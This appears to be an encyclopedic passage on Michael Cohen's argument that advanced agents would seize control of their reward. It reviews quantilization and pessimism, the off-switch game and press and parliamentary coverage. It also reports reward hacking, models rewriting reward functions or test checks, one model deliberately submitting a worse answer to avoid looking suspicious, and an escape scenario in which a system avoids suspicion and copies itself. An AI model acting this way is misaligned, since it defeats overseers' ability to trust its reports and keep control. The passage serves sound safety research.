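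The guarantee depends on how the reward differs from what the designers want. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, divides true performance into the reward the agent sees and a hidden part that only the demonstrations reflect. The bound is useful if the hidden part consists mainly of costs. But some human actions may have large hidden benefits that make up for hidden costs elsewhere, and a quantilizer might drop those actions while keeping the costly ones. If the hidden benefits have no upper limit but the hidden costs do, either pure imitation or full optimization gives a better guarantee than quantilization. If neither has a limit, only pure imitation has a guarantee.

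Carey tested quantilizers on altered versions of three standard tasks, using recordings of human play:

- In a car task, the reward was for moving right, but the real aim was to reach the finish quickly.
- In a hopping-robot task, the reward was for leaning forward, but the real aim was to stay up and move forward.
- In a pinball game, the reward was the score, but the designer did not want the agent to trap the ball between two bumpers.

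Ordinary reinforcement learners earned high reward but did badly at the real aim on all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 did much better than imitation on the hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks. The theory offered a guarantee only for pinball. Carey notes that the trained quantilizers only approximated the ideal one, because they had a limited number of recordings rather than the full human distribution.

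Repeated choices weaken the bound. With q = 0.1, one choice can make an action ten times as likely as it would be if the person chose. Ten such choices in a row can make a harmful sequence ten billion times as likely. A designer can avoid this by quantilizing once over complete policies, but ranking complete policies is much harder.

Cohen's main concern is that the trusted distribution will itself be a prediction. He thought that a quantilizer with an exact model of human behavior and q at one in a trillion could be very useful and still unlikely to take over the world. But a predictor gives some probability to actions no human would take. Suppose it gives a takeover plan a probability of one in a million, and the plan has the highest expected reward. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer follows the plan with probability 1 in 100,000. With q at one in a trillion, it follows the plan every time,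 because the plan alone fills the top fraction it samples from.

In their 2024 paper, Cohen and colleagues found the same weakness in divergence penalties, which are closely related to quantilization. A quantilizer's divergence from its trusted distribution is about ln(1/q), or 27.6 nats when q is one in a trillion. Cohen and colleagues add that some other measures of distance behave much worse. A limit on total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved from some actions to others, fails even with a perfect model of the human, because it can allow a policy to take a disastrous action 1% of the time when the human never would. Cohen suggested starting from the conservative imitator as a remedy for both methods.

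Current systems use simpler relatives of quantilization. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines models that control robots. A program scores many candidate actions, and always taking the top-scoring one increasingly favors actions whose scores are too high. With 75 candidates, choosing at random among the high-scoring ones raised safe completion by about 8 to 9 percentage points from an unsteered rate of 43.8%. Spreading the choice too widely lost most of this gain, and no single setting was best for both completion and safety. The paper calls the method a modest mitigation.

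### Risk aversion

The pessimistic agent of 2020 violates the assumption about rational planning. The main concern is still whether an agent pessimistic enough for people to trust would be useful.

Cohen was encouraged by RAMBO, a practical algorithm by Marc Rigter, Bruno Lacerda and Nick Hawes. It learns from a fixed set of recorded data, without exploring, by training two neural networks against each other. One is trained to find a policy with high reward, and the other to find a model of the environment that fits the data but in which that policy earns little reward. Cohen thought it plausible that a scaled-up version could yield a safe, superhuman agent, but the tests he described did not test the safety of such an agent.

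*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a simpler kind of pessimism to language models that generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score. It subtracts a penalty from the score of each answer that the system is uncertain about. The penalty helps when an unusual answer has a misleadingly high score, but it would not lower the score of an answer that exploits the scorer and looks typical.

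### Uncertainty about human preferences

In inverse reinforcement learning, an agent watches people act, infers their goal, and pursues it. Assistance games develop this idea into a two-player problem in which a person and an agent have the same goal, but only the person knows what it is.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell argued in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) that uncertainty about the goal gives an agent a reason to accept correction. For example, suppose an agent thinks an action is worth 10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. Proposing the action and letting the person decide whether to switch the agent off is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average if the person always judges correctly, so the agent has a reason to leave the switch alone.

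The incentive to defer weakens as the agent grows more certain or the person makes more mistakes. If the agent is 99% sure that the action is good and the person judges wrongly 5% of the time, acting at once is worth 9.8 and deferring is worth 9.4, so the agent prefers to bypass the person. Supporters can answer that designers should make the agent uncertain enough to keep deferring, but designers would then have to choose its starting beliefs well.

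The 2022 objection is that the agent might mistake the recording of human actions for the goal and seize the machine that receives the recordings.

Russell had answered a similar objection about reward in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). In an assistance game, a reward signal is only evidence about the actual reward, which depends on what the person wants. An agent that seized the signal would lose information about the actual reward without changing it. The same reply applies to recorded actions. Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning also treated reward as evidence about a goal.

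This reply is correct for an agent that already treats the signal as a report. Its designers have in effect built in the box model, which violates the assumption that the agent has no strong bias towards that model. The 2022 article criticizes approximate solutions to assistance games, in which the agent may have to learn how recordings relate to preferences. The dispute therefore depends on whether designers can fix that relationship in advance while the agent learns about everything else. The 2017 work on corrupted rewards gives reason for doubt, because it showed that treating rewards as evidence can fail unless the agent has some reliable way to check them.

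Cohen was less worried than some about the difficulty of working out what people want. He thought a world that truly maximized people's satisfaction would have to be fairly good, even if it wasn't exactly what they wanted.

### Exploiting a flawed test

Three kinds of behavior in trained systems can look like support for the 2022 argument:

- A system may exploit a flawed test, for example by writing code that passes the test without solving the problem.
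- It may edit the reward or the program that calculates it.
- It may plan to control the reward process permanently and stop people from interfering.

The 2022 argument predicts the last of these for sufficiently advanced agents. Exploiting a flawed test is much weaker evidence for that argument. Cohen dislikes the common name for such exploitation, "specification gaming", because the name suggests that a better specification would solve the problem. In his example, the magic box measures exactly what people want, and the agent still has a reason to cover the camera.

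Exploitation is well documented. In June 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported that it had detected cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a secret set of tests. METR's August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident found that the agents involved seemed mainly to want to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked.

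Højmark and colleagues also describe a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

These cases support the assumption that capable systems form hypotheses about how people score them. They also suggest that some systems will act on those hypotheses and consider whether people might notice. However, a model can do all this to finish its current task, without planning for later reward.

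### Editing the reward or its test

Researchers have observed systems editing their reward, mostly in experiments that made it easy. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 study in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of environments that became progressively easier to exploit. Some models then rewrote their own reward functions in a new environment without having been trained to do so, though in less than 1% of cases. Further training to behave well in the earlier environments or to be harmless did not eliminate the behavior. The review warns that ordinary training may never reproduce such an artificial sequence of environments.

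*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses a more direct setup, in which a language model can write to the environment that evaluates its code. The model can replace the test function's checks with print statements, so that the test always passes. The experiment shows what a model may do with write access, but not that a model would seek it.

Small learning agents can also get stuck tampering with their reward. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) studies homeostatic rewards, which depend on keeping an internal quantity near a target. When agents had an action that tampered with the reward, they learned to use it in all 80 runs across four settings. In one setting, they solved the task in only 1 of 20 runs, compared with all 20 when the action was unavailable.

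The researchers also calculated the best policy for some versions of the problem. It tampered once or twice and still reached the goal in 12 or 13 steps. This suggests that the trained agents failed because they learned a poor policy, not because endless tampering earned the most reward. The 2022 argument instead concerns an agent that plans well in a setting where intervention does earn the most reward.

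*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a similar collapse in a second experiment, which used a reward designed by an automated search. All 20 runs solved a task in which the agent had to find a key and open a door, but only 4 of 20 did when a free reset action was available. Here, too, the researchers supplied the means of tampering. Both experiments show that a learning algorithm can find and repeat a shortcut, but neither required the agent to work out where its reward came from or to deal with human opposition.

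### Following the grader against the developer

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, addressed a question closer to the dispute between Turner and Cohen: whether a model is trying to satisfy its grader (the automated process that scores its work) or to do what its developers want. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers changed what the models believed about the grader.

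The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of synthetic documents, such as articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents described a world in which the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. For the other, they swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to either break a promise to a supervisor or leave the task unfinished. The documents never described how AI models behave, so the copies could not imitate an example. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because a capable model might recognize a test and answer accordingly.

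The models were intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run focused on capabilities, without safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards task completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. In 14 other coding evaluations, which used harmless style choices such as single or double quotation marks, the tendency to follow the grader also rose on average during training, though the strength of the trend varied. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

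The researchers tested their method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

Højmark and colleagues also compared the open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that had learned to exploit tests. On average, behavior shifted towards the grader's preference by 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version trained to exploit tests. They cite other 2025 experiments in which training on open reward hacking increased misaligned behavior in unrelated situations. Telling a model during training that the exploit is acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, can reduce this effect but does not always prevent it.

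This is the most relevant evidence here for the assumption that advanced agents will not be strongly biased towards the intended goal. In the documents, the grader's judgment differed from what the developers wanted, much as the sheet of paper makes the number the camera sees differ from the number on the box. The late version of o3 mostly followed the grader. The result also weakens the case for expecting reinforcement learning to produce models that care only about the task.

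The method cannot distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that pleases the grader to protect some other goal. The o3 versions had no safety training, and the experiments covered only coding tasks. The models followed what they believed the grader wanted but did not take control of the grader.

### Lasting control

None of these experiments showed a system planning to secure its reward permanently. Højmark and colleagues mention seizing the reward process only as an extreme step that a reward-seeking model might attempt. Most of the experiments scored one task or episode at a time, so a model had little reason to protect rewards in the distant future. The experiments therefore barely test the later steps of the 2022 argument, in which an agent gains lasting control and defeats human resistance.

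The absence of such plans is also weak evidence against the argument, because Cohen expects agents to behave well when they are too weak to win a struggle with people.

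## How the press reported the 2022 paper

Cohen and colleagues published their article on reward intervention in *AI Magazine* on 29 August 2022. In September, Cohen summarized it on Twitter. He wrote that "under the conditions we have identified", an existential catastrophe was "not just possible, but likely", and called this a much stronger conclusion than any earlier publication's. The same month, Vice's technology site, Motherboard, ran a story about the article. The blog beSpacific reposted the story's opening under Motherboard's headline, *Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity*. DeepMind objected to being named. In January 2023, Cohen and Osborne presented the argument to the British Parliament.

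### Headlines and conditions

The warning of catastrophe in the press came from the paper itself. Cohen and colleagues had written that a sufficiently advanced agent "would likely intervene in the provision of goal-information, with catastrophic consequences", and that losing a contest with it for energy would be fatal. But they made this claim only about sufficiently advanced agents and under six assumptions. Motherboard's headline left out both limits and replaced "likely" with "will". The story's opening was closer to the paper because it called the outcome "likely".

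Several later headlines kept "likely" but dropped the conditions. One was BroBible's *Oxford And Google Deepmind Researchers Claim AI Will ‘Likely’ Eliminate Humanity*, though the article quoted Cohen's tweet in full. Tangermann's Futurism article, *Google and Oxford Scientists Publish Paper Claiming AI Will “Likely” Annihilate Humankind*, also quoted the tweet with its condition. Tangermann later wrote "if these assumptions hold true" but never said what they were.

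On 14 September, IFLScience published Felton's (2022) *Google Deepmind Scientist Warns AI Existential Catastrophe "Not Just Possible, But Likely"*. The line under the headline quoted Cohen's sentence without its opening condition. Felton did explain that the agent would have to be able to test its own hypotheses and beat people at any game as easily as people beat chimpanzees. These points roughly cover two or three of the six assumptions. Two days later the story appeared in India, in Das's (2022) *Google and Oxford scientists claim AI might destroy mankind in future*. The headline used the more cautious "might", but the first sentence referred to a "high probability".

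The University of Oxford gave the clearest account of the conditions. It began its article by explaining that the AI the paper described did not yet exist and that the conclusion was "subject to several assumptions".

The authors are partly responsible for the tone of the coverage. IFLScience took its headline from Cohen's tweet. Cohen and Hutter had used similarly strong language in their article for The Conversation, which The Decoder republished.

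Some reports got the technology or the argument wrong. Motherboard presented generative adversarial networks (GANs) as the background to the paper. In a GAN, one neural network produces images or other data, and a second is trained to distinguish them from real examples. Neither network explores an unfamiliar world or plans to secure its future reward, so the paper's argument does not apply to GANs.

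BroBible concluded that the researchers had "tested out" the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because someone told it to make them. The researchers ran no test, and the 2022 paper describes a different failure, in which the agent abandons the intended goal instead of pursuing it too far.

Tangermann and Das both wrote, in almost the same words, that machines would have an incentive to break their creators' rules and compete for limited resources. The agent in the paper does not have to break any rule in its program, because its designers built it to maximize reward. Tangermann also wrote that, according to the researchers, people could do little about the danger. But the paper reviews five possible remedies, and the University of Oxford quoted Cohen asking whether lawmakers could prevent the deployment of such agents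 and whether researchers could design safer ones.

### The affiliation dispute

DeepMind asked Vice's Motherboard to remove the company's name from its story. Motherboard reported the request in a follow-up article, *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*. A spokesperson said DeepMind "was not involved in this work" and Hutter had contributed only in his university position. The company called the affiliation listed in the paper an "error" and said the authors had requested corrections. It declined to say whether it agreed with the paper's conclusions.

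Motherboard replied by pointing out that the first line of Hutter's website listed both his DeepMind job and his honorary ANU post, and that the paper still listed both affiliations. Cohen asked for a similar correction, but Motherboard's policy was to change a headline only if it contained a factual error.

Motherboard was right about the affiliation. Hutter worked at DeepMind and co-wrote the paper, and the headline did not claim that the company had sponsored or approved the work. Later reports in Futurism, BroBible and Business Today went further and wrote of DeepMind or Google researchers in the plural, although Cohen and Osborne were both at Oxford. DeepMind's complaint, as Vice reported it, was about the affiliation. By Motherboard's own standard, the word "will" in its headline was a better reason for a correction, because the paper did not make an unconditional prediction.

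The title page of Cohen and Hutter's 2020 paper on pessimism had also listed Hutter under Google DeepMind and the ANU, so the 2022 listing looks more like a habit than a mistake. Neither listing is evidence that DeepMind took part in the research. It is unclear whether *AI Magazine* ever issued a correction.

Motherboard compared the dispute with the case of Timnit Gebru, a Google AI ethics researcher who co-authored a paper critical of large machine-learning models in 2020. According to Vice, Google demanded that she withdraw the paper and remove her name from it, then fired her. Gebru wrote on Twitter that when she had asked to publish under another affiliation, she "was met with laughter". Her case shows that Google had not always let researchers separate their outside work from the company. There is no report that DeepMind tried to stop the 2022 paper or punished Hutter for it.

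Few of the outlets that had repeated the original story seem to have added the denial. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, did report it.

### Evidence to Parliament

On 25 January 2023, Cohen and Osborne were the first witnesses in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's inquiry into the governance of AI (*Oral evidence*, 2023). Both had already submitted written evidence. The committee had opened the inquiry in October 2022, a month after the press coverage, but there is no evidence that the coverage prompted it.

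Cohen told the committee that superhuman AI carried a particular risk, "which is that it could kill everyone". He compared an AI system to a dog that learns to do what its owner wants in return for treats. If the dog finds the treat cupboard, it no longer needs to obey. A bear in the woods would probably take the treats by force. Cohen said developers train AI for long-term tasks in a broadly similar way, so a system that could take control of its feedback would behave completely differently from one that could not.

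Tracey Crouch, a Conservative MP, took this to mean that nobody could reduce the risk. Cohen disagreed, saying that regulation could leave alone systems that only predict or that imitate people, because the danger did not come from them. He argued that "AI is the wrong concept" for a law because nobody agrees on its definition. He proposed regulating "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world". Regulators could then judge a system by the design of its algorithm, without interpreting the neural network that training produces.

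Two other Conservative members were more skeptical:

- Stephen Metcalfe asked why people could not just pull the plug. Cohen replied that they could today, but that a much smarter system would avoid raising suspicion until it had copied itself to another machine. Metcalfe called this scenario unrealistic.
- Aaron Bell compared the worry to fears that the particle accelerator at CERN would destroy the universe. Cohen answered that the fears about CERN had faded when academics looked closely, while closer study of advanced planning agents had strengthened the concern.

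Cohen saw a small chance of such a system within five years and thought that it might also take another 60.

Osborne considered the bleak scenario realistic but spent much of the session on more immediate problems, including biased data, jobs, medical diagnosis and competition between technology companies. Osborne also suggested that if countries came to believe advanced AI was as dangerous as nuclear weapons, they might agree on similar controls.

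Newspapers and websites concentrated on extinction, in reports such as The Independent's *‘Superhuman AI’ could cause human extinction, MPs told* and TRT World's *Researchers warn AI could one day 'kill everyone'* (2023). Both headlines kept Cohen's "could", so they were more accurate than Motherboard's. TRT World also quoted a warning about "eliminating the whole human race", a phrase that is not in the transcript of the two researchers' oral evidence but may come from their written submission.

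Osborne had said only that "perhaps we could arrive at similar frameworks" to those for nuclear weapons, but The Independent reported that the researchers had advised regulating AI in the same way as nuclear weapons. Futurism, relying on The Telegraph, reported much the same. Computer Weekly led instead with Osborne's warning that large technology companies were willing to abandon safeguards to keep up with competitors.

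### What the committee and the government did

The committee, by then renamed the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, used the evidence in its interim report of 31 August 2023, *The governance of artificial intelligence*. In the section on the last of its twelve challenges, the "Existential challenge", the committee cited Osborne's comparison with nuclear weapons and quoted a thought experiment from Cohen. Cohen imagined a button on Mars labeled "geopolitical dominance" that would actually kill everyone, and said that no country would race to press it if they all understood what it did.

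The committee did not adopt Cohen's conclusion. It reported disagreement about whether existential risks were realistic, and said that an inspection system like those for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons would be difficult to achieve. It also wrote that people should not see AI as producing "sentient machines capable of self-improvement and independent decisions". It did call for a "tightly-focussed AI Bill", mainly because the United Kingdom might otherwise have to follow rules written in the European Union and the United States.

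The committee published its final report on 28 May 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*. Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs* reported that the committee recommended the next government be ready to legislate if regulators lacked the powers to protect the public.

The new government replied on 10 January 2025. It agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult soon on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models (SCL, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, 2025). The law firm Burges Salmon expected the consultation that spring. The government's AI update of September 2026 still listed no bill on frontier AI.

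If the promised rules became law, they would cover the most powerful models in general, whereas Cohen had proposed rules for one class of algorithms.

### The 2024 proposal in *Science*

Cohen developed his proposal with the legal scholars Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. They published it in *Science* on 5 April 2024, arguing that developers "should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable" long-term planning agents and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

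They argue for a ban on the grounds that advanced agents are difficult to test. To learn whether an agent would escape human control, testers have to give it an opportunity to escape. A real opportunity makes the test dangerous, but a capable agent may recognize a fake one and behave well until it gets a real one. Cohen and colleagues therefore considered tests unlikely to reveal the danger. Cohen had similarly told the MPs that repeated tests would not help much against a catastrophic failure.

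The proposal covers more systems than the 2022 argument. Cohen and colleagues argued that long-term planning agents in general, not only those that maximize reward, have an incentive to deceive people and resist human control. The proposal therefore avoids part of Turner's objection to the 2022 argument.

The phrase "sufficiently capable" is harder to turn into a rule. Regulators would need to set the threshold before anyone built an agent that crossed it, so they could not find it by testing such an agent. Controls on resources are a practical substitute, but they would fail if developers built a dangerous agent with less computing power than regulators expected. Regulators would also have to classify mixed systems, such as language models that combine text prediction, which Cohen would leave legal, with reinforcement learning on longer tasks.

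Cohen presented the proposal at Oxford in December 2024, at an event the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative announced as *‘Regulating advanced AI systems’ with Michael Cohen* (2024). By July 2026, the paper had 32 citations in the Scopus database. *Position* (2025) names Cohen among the researchers worried about existential risk, but argues for regulating AI agents according to the sequences of actions they take autonomously. Cohen and his co-authors would instead have regulators act before anyone builds the agent. No government is known to have adopted their ban.
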